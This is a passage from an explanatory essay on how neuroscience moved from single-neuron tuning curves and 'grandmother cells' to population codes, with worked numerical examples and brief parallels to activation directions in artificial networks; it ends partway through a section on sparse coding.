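# From single-neuron tuning to population codes in neuroscience, and from neurons to feature directions in AI interpretability

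## Tuning, population codes and directions: the basic ideas

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Researchers can explain how such a network works in terms of individual neurons or patterns across many neurons. For much of the twentieth century, neuroscientists recorded from one neuron at a time and asked what it responds to. From about the 1980s, many of them turned to populations of neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study how an AI model's internal states and computations produce its behaviour, made a similar shift within about a decade. They began by labelling single artificial neurons and later looked for directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. In both fields, later evidence has partly restored the single neuron as a unit of explanation.

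### Firing rates and tuning curves

A neuron signals mainly by brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. The voltage across the cell's membrane is about −70 millivolts at rest. *From End to End*, a survey of single-neuron recording, describes how the voltage swings to positive values in about a millisecond during a spike and then recovers. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information has to lie in how many occur and when. The simplest measure is the firing rate, which is the number of spikes in a time window divided by the window's length. Neuroscientists have relied on it since 1926, when Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman hung weights from a muscle and found that heavier weights produced more spikes in its sensory nerves.

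To measure it, an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the fluid between cells. The tip picks up voltage changes from several neurons at once, so the experimenter has to work out which spike came from which cell. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, describe the usual procedure, in which software filters out the slow fluctuations, marks each moment the voltage passes a threshold (typically three to five times the estimated noise level), cuts out the two or three milliseconds around it, and groups these snippets by shape. Each group should correspond to one neuron, because a cell's form and its distance from the electrode give its spikes a characteristic shape.

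The groups often do not separate, so even identifying a single neuron requires inference. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports that 12 laboratories inserted 699 probes into the brains of 139 mice and extracted 621,733 candidate units, of which only 75,708 passed the tests for a well-isolated single neuron.

Once the experimenter knows which neuron produced the spikes, they can vary the stimulus. A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against one property of the stimulus or action, such as the angle of a line. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) uses the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many V1 neurons fire fastest for an edge at one particular angle, called the preferred orientation, and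 more slowly as the edge turns away from it, which gives a bell-shaped curve.

A bell-shaped curve does not describe every neuron well. In the macaque recordings analysed in *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, 457 of 675 units passed a fairly lenient test, which required the curve to account for at least half of the variation in a unit's average rate across angles. The average rate also leaves out spike timing. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies of the auditory system in which precisely timed spike patterns carried information that the coarse rates of other neurons could not replace. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the tuning curve a descriptive tool and warn that treating it as a mechanism distracts from other influences on a neuron, such as the activity of the network around it.

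### Three neurons and one line

A small calculation shows why one tuned neuron is not enough. Zhang, Wei and Kay (2020), in *Understanding multivariate brain activity*, simulated V1 neurons with a formula that they chose to agree with measurements in primates:

rate = 1 + 19 × exp(2 × (cos(2d) − 1))

Here d is the difference between the line's angle and the neuron's preferred angle. The rate peaks at 20 spikes per second when d is zero and falls to a little over 1 when the line stands at right angles to the preferred one. Take three such neurons, A, B and C, with preferred angles of 0°, 60° and 120°. (Angles of lines repeat after 180°, since a line turned halfway round looks the same.) Their average rates, in spikes per second, are:

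| Angle of the line | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20° | 12.9 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 40° | 4.6 | 12.9 | 1.4 |
| 60° | 1.9 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 80° | 1.4 | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| 100° | 1.4 | 4.6 | 12.9 |
| 120° | 1.9 | 1.9 | 20.0 |

Suppose an experimenter records only neuron B, and it fires at 12.9 spikes per second. The line could be at 40° or 80°, because both are 20° from B's preferred angle. Recording A and C as well resolves the ambiguity, because the rates of A, B and C are 4.6, 12.9 and 1.4 at 40°, but 1.4, 12.9 and 4.6 at 80°. No two angles produce the same three rates. The three neurons form a small population code, a representation carried by the joint activity of several neurons, none of which suffices alone.

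If neurons were perfectly reliable, A and B would be enough. C matters because neurons are noisy and the curves of A and B are nearly flat over part of the range. Between 100° and 120°, A's rate changes by about half a spike per second and B's by 2.7, while C's changes by 7.1. Zhang and colleagues assumed, as modellers commonly do, that a neuron's spike count varies from trial to trial with a variance equal to its mean. B's count over one second at 40° would then have a standard deviation of about 3.6, so a change of half a spike would be too small to detect on a single trial.

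### Reading the code with a weighted sum

The three numbers together determine the angle, and the simplest candidate for reading it out is a linear readout. This multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. Weights of −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C, with a threshold of zero, distinguish a line at 40° from one at 80°. The sum is 1.4 − 4.6 = −3.2 at 40° and +3.2 at 80°. The same weights give a positive sum for every angle between 60° and 150° and a negative sum for all others. Neuron B contributes nothing to the decision, even though it fires more strongly than A or C for both lines.

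With one second of spikes from a single trial, and noise that is independent between neurons, this readout picks the wrong line about 9 per cent of the time (counting ties as coin flips). Summing ten independent neurons of each type in the same way brings the error below one in ten thousand. This improvement depends heavily on the neurons being independent. When Zhang and colleagues simulated pools of up to 400 neurons and used a linear classifier to tell 88° from 92°, accuracy fell as neurons with similar tuning shared more of their noise. When they shuffled the same correlations so that these no longer followed the tuning, stronger correlations improved accuracy. The information in a population therefore depends on how its neurons vary together as well as on each one's tuning curve.

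The usual reason for restricting the readout to a weighted sum, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues explain in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, is that a single downstream neuron or layer could plausibly perform such a linear readout. This makes the decoder a rough model of what the brain itself could do. A more flexible decoder would extract more, because a linear decoder can miss information that is present in some other form. The linear decoder's accuracy therefore sets a lower bound on what the population contains.

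Successful decoding also does not show that anything downstream uses the information. Pohl and colleagues treat this as a separate, causal question, which calls for intervening on the neurons. Their example is an experiment by Daniel Salzman and colleagues, who stimulated neurons in the middle temporal area, a motion-sensitive part of the monkey cortex, and found that the animals' reports shifted towards the direction of motion those neurons preferred.

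### Artificial neurons, activation vectors and directions

An artificial neuron works much like the readout just described. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights of −1, 0 and +1 and a constant of zero, such a neuron would output 3.2 for the line at 80° and 0 for the line at 40°. Training sets the weights. A layer is a group of artificial neurons that compute in parallel and pass their outputs to the next layer.

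A layer's activation vector is the list of all its neurons' activities for one input, so a layer of 4,096 neurons gives a vector of 4,096 numbers. Language models compute a new vector at each layer for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The computer already holds these values, so researchers can read them without electrodes or spike sorting.

Three numbers are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, and 4,096 numbers are the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space, though we can't picture it. Neuroscientists such as Kriegeskorte and Wei likewise treat the rates of n neurons as a point in n-dimensional space. As the line in the example turns through 180°, the point for A, B and C travels around a closed loop. The space has one coordinate axis per neuron, and together these axes are called the neuron basis. "Neuron B is active" describes the point's position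 along one axis. A linear readout describes its position along some other direction, here the one towards more C and less A. The weighted sum is proportional to how far along that direction the point lies.

That raises the question of whether the axes deserve any special attention. If we use only neurons A and C, the line at 40° gives the point (4.6, 1.4) and the line at 80° gives (1.4, 4.6). Turning the axes by 45° replaces the two neurons with two new units, (C − A)/√2 and (C + A)/√2, and the points become (−2.3, 4.3) and (2.3, 4.3). Each original neuron responds to both lines, to different degrees, whereas the first new unit separates the lines perfectly and the second responds to them identically. Yet the distance between the two points is 4.6 in both cases, and any weighted sum of the original pair can be written as a weighted sum of the new pair, with different weights.

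Kriegeskorte and Wei define the geometry of a code as the distances between the response patterns for all pairs of stimuli. They state the general result that tuning curves determine this geometry, but different sets of tuning curves can produce the same one. Someone who cares only about what a linear readout can extract therefore has no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

There are reasons, though, not to treat the neuron axes as arbitrary. A biological neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and its noise grows with its rate. Adding a constant to the rates would get around the limit at zero, but it would not change how the noise grows. An artificial layer applies a simple function to each neuron's total input separately, so its computation treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Whether those axes line up with anything meaningful is an experimental question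 that much of the later research addresses.

### Localist and distributed codes

In a localist code, each unit stands for one thing, so you can tell what is represented from which unit is active. The extreme case is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. In a fully distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

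Ten units that are either on or off can represent ten things if each thing has its own unit (a localist code), or 1,024 if each pattern of activity stands for a different thing. However, a localist code can represent several things at once without ambiguity, by turning on the unit for each. When patterns stand for things, combining them can be ambiguous. For example, combining 110 and 011 gives 111, which may already be the code for something else.

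Most real codes lie somewhere between these ends, depending partly on tuning width. A neuron that responds only within a degree or two of its preferred angle identifies that angle almost by itself but is silent for nearly everything else, so three such neurons would leave most lines unrepresented. A broadly tuned neuron responds to many angles, but its rate changes slowly, so nearby angles are hard to tell apart. *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli* presents this trade-off as the background to the use of large populations in sensory systems. Panzeri and colleagues add that more neurons widen the range of stimuli represented if their tuning curves do not overlap, and allow finer discrimination in the regions of overlap if the curves partly overlap.

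Information can also be unevenly distributed across a population. Panzeri and colleagues discuss recordings in which a small subset of neurons carried essentially all the information in the observed population. The report later covers neurons whose response to a combination of properties is not the sum of each property's separate effect, and superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

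### Failed findings and conceptual corrections

Suppose a laboratory records neuron B, finds that its response peaks at 60°, and concludes that B is the brain's detector for lines at 60°. This conclusion can be wrong in two different ways.

Other laboratories might repeat the recording and find no peak. That would be a failed finding, in which the data do not recur. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data, and a failed finding does not meet this definition. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes one case in neuroscience, a dispute over whether connections between neurons in nematode worms change strength according to the order in which the cells fire.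 Experiments gave conflicting results, and the difference turned out to depend on whether the worms were pigmented or albino.

Alternatively, every laboratory might find the same peak at 60°, and the claim could still be wrong, because B's rate cannot distinguish 40° from 80° and the angle can be read only from A, B and C together. This correction is conceptual. The tuning curve is still accurate, but it was wrongly taken to show that B could detect the angle by itself, when the unit that encodes the angle is the group of neurons.

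The philosopher Feest (2024), writing about psychology in *What is the Replication Crisis a Crisis Of?*, distinguishes data that are replicable from data that support the intended conclusion about a phenomenon. Supporting the conclusion is the stronger requirement. The National Academies similarly note that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original results were correct.

The distinction between the two kinds of error depends on separating data from claims, and not every definition of replication does so. In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) define a replication as any study whose possible outcomes would all count as diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. They reject the common view that to replicate is to repeat a procedure and see whether the finding recurs. By their definition, a population recording that undermined the "detector" reading of neuron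 B could count as a failed replication, even though B's tuning curve came out the same.

A single-neuron claim can also suffer from both problems at once. Banga and colleagues had ten laboratories aim the same type of probe at the same site in mice performing the same task, for a total of 121 replicates. Firing rates reproduced well across laboratories. The proportion of neurons that responded to a single task variable, such as the stimulus or the animal's choice, sometimes did not, and tests that used a neuron's full response profile were more reproducible. Some findings about what individual neurons respond to are therefore unreliable, whether or not the neuron is the right unit of analysis.

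The changes in neuroscience and in interpretability may mostly be conceptual corrections. V1 neurons were still tuned to orientation after neuroscientists turned to populations, and the debate since has been about what a tuned neuron is part of.

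## The single neuron as the unit of explanation, 1953 to 1972

Between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, neuroscientists came to explain perception by asking what individual cells respond to. Most of the work was on vision. It began with the frog's retina, then moved to the cat's primary visual cortex and later to a region of the monkey's temporal lobe where some cells responded to hands and faces.

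### The frog's eye

The fibres of the retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, form the optic nerve. In the 1930s Keffer Hartline recorded from these cells in the frog and sorted them by whether they fired when a small spot of light came on, when it went off, or both times. He called the patch of retina where a change of light could make a cell fire its receptive field. In *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina*, the British physiologist Horace Barlow (1953) found that dimming at the edge of an "off" cell's field strengthens its response to dimming at the centre. In "on-off" cells, light coming on in the far periphery weakens the response to a spot in the middle, so the response depends on how the light in one area compares with the light around it.

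In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues suspected that testing with spots of light would be misleading if the eye's job is to detect patterns. They placed a frog inside an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across and moved small objects over its inner surface with a magnet held outside. They used an electrode to record from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from the fibres' endings in the tectum, the main visual area of the frog's brain.

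Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. Some kept firing as long as a sharp edge stayed in the field, some fired only while an edge moved, and some fired when the light dimmed. The fourth group responded best to small dark objects with curved boundaries, and Lettvin and colleagues considered these fibres the most remarkable. One such fibre did not respond when they moved a dark square through its field edge first, but fired well when a corner led. When they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, the fibre did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

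Lettvin's group wrote that they were tempted to call these cells "bug perceivers". Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, uses the more familiar name, "bug detectors", for cells that Barlow had described in 1953. Barlow disliked this kind of label. Writing about the rabbit's retina in 1964, he and two colleagues agreed with much of what Lettvin's group had said but added that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014). The complaint is fair, because the recordings established what made the fibres fire, but the frog lay still on a cork platform throughout, so they could not establish that it uses those fibres to catch insects.

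Lettvin and colleagues also theorized that the brain combines the signals from these fibres. The four groups end in separate layers of the tectum. Each layer contains a continuous map of the retina, and the four maps line up. A tectal cell whose branches reach up through all four layers would therefore receive what they called a "fourfold signature" for each place in the image. They suggested that the frog could find the outline of an object by looking for an area where this signature stays roughly constant.

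### Orientation cells in the cat

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording in the cat's primary visual cortex with the circular spots that had worked in the retina, but the cortical cells mostly did not respond. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, recounts how in 1958, after hours of recording from one unresponsive cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into the projecting instrument and the cell fired "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge crossing the retina at a particular angle, not to the dot.

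Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, explained this preference for angles by mapping where a spot of light raised or suppressed a cell's firing. Light in a narrow vertical strip excited one cell, and light in the areas on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, lay mostly on the strip and drove the cell strongly. The same slit turned horizontal covered a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory areas, and the cell did not respond. The cell also did not respond to a large spot covering the whole field, because excitation and inhibition cancelled.

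Three years later, in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported on a larger sample of 303 cells from 40 cats. They classed 233 as "simple", meaning that a map of the cell's receptive field made with spots of light was enough to predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to other shapes. The other 70 were "complex". These also needed a slit, bar or edge at the right angle, often to within 5 or 10 degrees, but it could lie almost anywhere in a fairly large field.

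Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the two types form a hierarchy. The thalamus relays signals from the eye to the cortex. A simple cell would receive input from several thalamic cells whose round fields lie along a line, so it would respond best to a line at that angle. A complex cell would receive input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at different positions, so it would respond to that angle at any of them. Hubel and Wiesel warned readers not to take their diagrams of this scheme literally, but the obvious extrapolation was that further stages would produce cells for corners, then shapes, and eventually whole objects.

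### Which cells the method found

These laboratories all used nearly the same procedure. The experimenter lowered one electrode until a single cell's spikes stood out, searched for the part of the visual field that affected the cell, and varied the stimulus until the cell fired vigorously. The experimenter then tested which changes weakened the response and described the cell by the stimulus that made it fire most.

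An electrode outside a cell detects it only by its spikes, so a cell that rarely fires is easy to miss. Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged in 1959 that their sample might be biased against smaller cells and cells with no spontaneous activity. The sample was also small because each cell took hours to study. They recorded several hundred units but based their account on 45, each of which they had watched for two to nine hours.

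For the 1962 study they kept patterns moving in front of the cat while the electrode advanced, so that they might detect a quiet cell by its response. This works only for cells that respond to the patterns shown. They observed that, apart from visibly injured cells, every unit they recorded responded to visual stimulation, and they reported no sign of unresponsive cells in this part of the cortex. The lack of any sign is much weaker evidence than it seems, since a cell that stayed silent throughout would never have been counted.

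The description of a cell also depends on which stimuli are tried. Hubel and Wiesel could find the best stimulus for a complex cell only by trial and error, and they noted the risk of over- or underestimating how complicated that stimulus is. Their table lists 117 of their 233 simple cells as "uncategorized" because they had studied them mainly with moving stimuli. They thought some of these might have turned out to be complex cells on closer study.

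Lettvin and colleagues chose the simple description deliberately. They argued that measuring how a fibre's response depends on curvature alone would require testing every arrangement of three spots moving in many different ways, which was hardly feasible. So they named each group of fibres for the quality that excited it most. In the tectum they recorded many similar endings at once, and valued this because the differences between individual fibres cancelled out. This is a sensible way to find what a group has in common, but it discards the variation that a population code might use. Naming a single neuron for its peak response similarly leaves out the rest of its tuning curve.

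The experimenter's expectations matter too. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, admitted that his own had probably made him miss a discovery. He had tested whether ganglion cells in the frog respond only to the direction of movement that makes the animal's eyes follow. They did not, and he dropped the idea. Some cells had seemed to prefer one direction, but it was usually the wrong one for his hypothesis, and he put these down as "funny" results. He was not fully convinced that such cells exist until he and a colleague found them in the rabbit.

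The orientation cells are real despite this bias. A cell that fires for a vertical slit but not for a horizontal one does so however the experimenter found it. The bias does affect claims about proportions, such as how much of the cortex consists of cells with one clear preference. Single electrodes could not settle those claims, but large-scale recordings have since tested them.

### Gnostic units and the cells for hands and faces

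In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extrapolated from Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. He proposed that the top of each sensory hierarchy contains "gnostic" neurons, each representing a familiar thing as a whole, such as a particular face. He grouped them into "gnostic fields" for categories such as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places, and drew these fields on a map of the human cortex.

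Gross traces Konorski's idea to three sources. The first was the hierarchy. The second was work showing that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, were worse at telling objects apart by sight. The third was Konorski's experience with patients who had agnosia, the inability to recognise things despite adequate sight, which could be quite specific, affecting faces for example. He inferred that a lesion in one gnostic field should abolish recognition of one category, which made his proposal testable. Some of his predictions held up. For example, he placed the field for faces in the ventral temporal cortex, roughly where later researchers found face-selective areas.

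For about a decade, almost everyone who cited the book cited its chapters on learning. Gross was an exception. He reviewed it for *Science* in 1968, and soon afterwards he and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and to faces. The hand cells preferred the shape of a human or monkey hand, and their responses dropped sharply if the hand pointed in a different direction (Thomas and French, 2016, *Grandmother cells*). Konorski thought such cells confirmed his theory.

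The face cells supported only part of Konorski's idea of gnostic units. Gross points out that even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of faces, whereas a gnostic unit for one person should respond only to that person. He adds that there was little good evidence of similar cells for other things that matter to a monkey, such as fruit or branches. He suspects that Konorski's book and the talk around MIT primed his team to notice the cells it did find. The team may have been lucky in what it expected, unlike Barlow.

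### A joke about mothers

Jerome Lettvin, who worked on the frog experiments, told his MIT students a story about grandmother cells. In it, the neurosurgeon Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", from any angle and even in caricature. He destroys these cells in his patient Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursday nights but has no idea who cooked them. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

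Sources disagree about the date. The abstract of Gross's history dates the story to 1967, but the article itself gives "around 1969", citing a letter Lettvin wrote to Barlow in 1995. Thomas and French also write that Lettvin coined the term two years after Konorski's 1967 book. The later date fits better because Roth's novel came out in 1969. Also, according to the abstract, Konorski developed his idea "a few years earlier" than the story, which cannot be right if both date from 1967.

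Lettvin did not know of Konorski's proposal when he made up the story. The phrase "grandmother cell" spread, and in 1973 the neurobiologist Colin Blakemore wrote of a "great debate" over it. Textbooks, Gross observes, often used the idea as a "straw man or foil" for theories in which many cells together represent an object. The textbook version, with one cell per grandmother, was cruder than either original. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, and Konorski also assumed duplicates, so that a person who lost one neuron could still recognize a relative.

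### Barlow's five dogmas

The fullest defence of explaining perception through single neurons came from Barlow in 1972. He set out five propositions, which he called dogmas, in *Single Units and Sensation*. In paraphrase:

1. To understand the nervous system, one has to study how cells interact, because behaviour depends on the organised pattern of those interactions. Larger and smaller scales are less useful.
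2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as they can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that drives it best. Experience, as well as development, matches trigger features to patterns that recur in the animal's surroundings.
4. A perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very many high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word denotes.
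5. A high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow had worked out the last of these in his 1969 paper. An idealised cell whose trigger feature is an increase in light might have adapted to a light that delivers an average of 10 photons in some interval. If 15 photons then arrive, the evidence for an increase is weak, because an unchanged light would deliver 15 or more about 8 per cent of the time. The chance of 20 or more is about 0.3 per cent. Barlow proposed that the cell's firing rate should follow the negative logarithm of this probability, which is about 1.1 for 15 photons and 2.5 for 20. Recordings he made in the cat with William Levick had some of the predicted shape, although the cells' firing rates levelled off at around 100 spikes per second.

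People later confused the fourth dogma with grandmother cells, an idea Barlow criticised in the same article. He thought a percept has too many aspects for a single cell to represent. In 1890 William James had imagined a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches, and in 1940 Charles Sherrington had rejected it in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow extended the metaphor by calling his neurons cardinals, since there are more cardinals than popes. Konorski's duplicate cells all carry the same message, whereas several cardinals with different trigger features must be active together to make up one percept.

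Later evidence against one cell per percept therefore did not refute anything Barlow had claimed. His position could still be challenged on how small the active set is and on whether each cell's message means something when read alone. The fifth dogma commits him to saying that it does. Suppose neuron B from the earlier three-neuron example fires at 12.9 spikes per second. Barlow's rule treats that as moderate evidence for a line at 60°, when the line is actually at 40° or 80°. He could reply that other active cells would determine the angle, but then some of the meaning lies in the combination.

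## Population codes against grandmother cells, 1980 to 2010

In Barlow's 1972 account, each active cell still had its own meaning, about as complex as a word's. In the 1980s, psychologists and computer scientists who built artificial networks argued that a single unit need not have such a definite meaning. Physiologists found a good example of a population code in the monkey's motor cortex. In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients found cells that fired for one actress or one building, and the argument over grandmother cells started again.

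### The case against one cell per thing

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued for distributed codes in a form that both neuroscience and AI adopted. They compared networks that use these codes, which they called "distributed representations", with localist networks.

A network with one unit per thing needs a unit for anything it may have to represent, including combinations. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, gives the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. The brain must either set aside a neuron for this combination in advance or find one when it is needed. Finding one is hard because the neuron must already have the right connections. In a collection of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one unit connects to a particular set of six is about one in a million. A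 distributed network needs no spare unit, since it can create a new pattern by slightly changing many existing connections. The objection to one unit per thing is much weaker for familiar individual things, because an adult knows perhaps tens of thousands of them and has tens of billions of neurons.

A local code is also fragile, because losing a unit means losing whatever it stood for. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to associate 20 three-letter strings with arbitrary "meanings", each a random selection from 30 semantic units. Twenty intermediate units linked the letters to the meanings, and each helped represent many words. The trained network gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, it failed 140 times in 10,000 tests. The failures were typically spread over several words, and no word was lost completely. In 83 of the 140 failures,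 the network produced exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compared these errors to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which someone shown PEACH may say "apricot".

Duplicate cells, which both Konorski and Lettvin allowed for, would avoid this problem, so the fragility argument works only against a code with exactly one cell per thing.

The argument from generalisation is harder to answer. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A distributed network generalises this way automatically because the patterns for the two apes share many units, so changing the connections from the chimpanzee pattern also changes the effects of the gorilla pattern. Later training on the fact that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions corrects the connections from the units that all apes share, but leaves the liking for onions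 attached to the units that distinguish chimpanzees.

A localist network needs an extra process to do the same, such as letting activity spread from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals. Hinton and colleagues conceded that this makes the two kinds of network hard to tell apart, because thinking of one thing then activates many units in both. They also conceded that overlap causes interference when a network has to remember unrelated facts.

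In the same collection of papers, Paul Smolensky described units and concepts as two sets of axes for the same space. If a network only computes weighted sums, the laws governing it have the same form whether they are written in terms of units or concepts, so neither description is more fundamental. The two descriptions are not equivalent in most networks, because these also apply a nonlinear function to each unit.

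### Coarse coding

Coarse coding is a distributed code for quantities such as position, in which each unit responds anywhere within a broad zone and the zones overlap. Hinton and colleagues asked how precisely a fixed number of these units, each either on or off, can locate a dot in a plane. The activity pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so they measured accuracy by counting the edges the dot crosses as it moves a standard distance. For n circular zones of radius r, scattered at random, this count is proportional to n × r.

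If 100 units cover a square with one-metre sides and each has its own tile in a 10 × 10 grid, a dot moving straight across the square passes through 10 different codes. If each unit instead responds within a circle of radius 10 centimetres, the dot enters about 20 circles, so the set of active units changes about 40 times (ignoring border effects). With a radius of 20 centimetres, it changes about 80 times. Larger circles make each unit less informative about the dot's position, but the combination of active units locates the dot more precisely.

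In a space with k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). Doubling the radius r multiplies accuracy by 32 for a feature with six parameters. Widening the zones doesn't improve accuracy for a feature with one parameter, such as the angle of a line. The calculation leaves out noise, so it doesn't contradict the earlier point that broad tuning makes nearby angles harder to tell apart.

Coarse coding fails when too many dots are present at once, because several fall within each zone and different combinations can produce the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues suggested as a rough rule that the zones should be about as wide as the spacing between dots that are present together. Neighbouring dots also activate nearly the same units, so they have similar effects on the rest of the network. This is usually fine for spatial tasks but is a problem if neighbours require very different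 responses.

A distributed code can also contain information that a linear readout cannot extract. For example, *wig* and *leg* are English words, but *weg* and *lig* are not. If each unit responds to one letter in one position, no set of weights can make a decision unit fire only for the words. The weights for *w* and *i* must together exceed the threshold, and so must those for *l* and *e*, so all four must add up to more than twice the threshold. But the weights for *w* and *e* must not exceed it together, and neither must those for *l* and *i*, so the same four weights must add up to no more than twice the threshold. (The final *g* adds the same amount for every string, so it doesn't affect the result.) Hinton and colleagues solved the problem by adding units that respond to the pairs *wi* and *le*.

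### The population vector

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) studied how neurons in the motor cortex represent the direction of an arm movement. They trained rhesus monkeys to hold a central button and then reach for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up. The surrounding buttons were 12.5 centimetres from the centre, in directions spread evenly through three-dimensional space. They measured each neuron's firing rate from the moment the target lit up until the end of the movement.

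Of the 282 neurons they studied, 41 showed no significant effect of direction and another 17 had an effect that did not fit their model. The other 224 fitted this formula:

rate = b + k × cos(θ)

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's offset level and k is the strength of its tuning. One cell, with a b of 17.4 and a k of 17.3, fired at nearly 35 spikes per second for its preferred direction, at 17 for movements at right angles to it and at almost zero for the opposite direction. Like neuron B's rate, a single cell's rate is ambiguous, because it is the same for all directions at the same angle from the preferred one. The experimenters found no cells that changed their firing for only one or two neighbouring directions.

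To read the direction from the whole group, Georgopoulos and his colleagues gave each cell an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the cell's rate minus b. If the rate is below b, the length is negative and the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of all the arrows is the population vector.

An example with four imaginary cells and movement on a flat surface shows how this works. Every cell has a b of 20 and a k of 15, and the arm moves at 30° above the rightward direction.

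| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus 20 | Rightward part of arrow | Upward part of arrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right (0°) | 33.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Up (90°) | 27.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Left (180°) | 7.0 | −13.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Down (270°) | 12.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Sum | | | 26.0 | 15.0 |

An arrow that goes 26 to the right and 15 up points at 30°, the correct direction. The cell that prefers leftward movement contributes as much as the one that prefers rightward movement, because its low rate is evidence against leftward movement. If noise makes the "right" cell fire at 28 instead of 33, the arrow turns to about 36°. With hundreds of cells, one such error would barely change the arrow's direction.

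The method also needs preferred directions that are spread fairly evenly. If a second "right" cell replaces the "down" cell, the vector points at about 11°, even though every cell still follows the formula exactly. In the monkeys, the preferred directions covered the whole range.

Across the eight movements, the population vector of the 224 cells was off by 15.8° on average. With 12 cells drawn at random, the average error rose to 29.7°. In a second monkey, only 12 cells fitted the formula, and the average error was 30.4°. An arm that set off 15.8° in the wrong direction would miss its button by about 3.5 centimetres, so the vector is accurate for a sum of such imprecise signals but less precise than the monkey's own reaches.

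This test was easy because it used the same eight movements that had determined each cell's preferred direction. Georgopoulos reported a preliminary check with 88 cells, new starting points and eight new directions, in which the vector again predicted the movements well. In *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (1988), Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz extended the analysis to 475 tuned cells.

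The vector also predicted movements before they began, as the group found by calculating it every 20 milliseconds after the target lit up in two-dimensional experiments. When a monkey had to wait for up to three seconds, the vector pointed towards the planned target throughout the wait. These results do not show that the brain itself computes this vector sum, but reading out the direction was enough for later brain-computer interfaces. *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* describes one that used the same method with about 18 cells.

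### Sparse coding

A typical motor cell changes its firing for movements in almost any direction. Barlow had proposed that the senses instead use a code that keeps as few neurons active as possible. Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* tested whether this principle could explain the orientation cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found.

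They treated a small patch of an image as a sum of basis functions, which are themselves small image patterns:

image ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a pattern and each a is a coefficient, which says how much of that pattern the image contains. The coefficients play the part of neural activity. Their procedure looks for patterns and coefficients that minimise a cost with two terms:

cost = (squared difference between the image and the sum) + λ × (sum of S(a/σ) over all coefficients)

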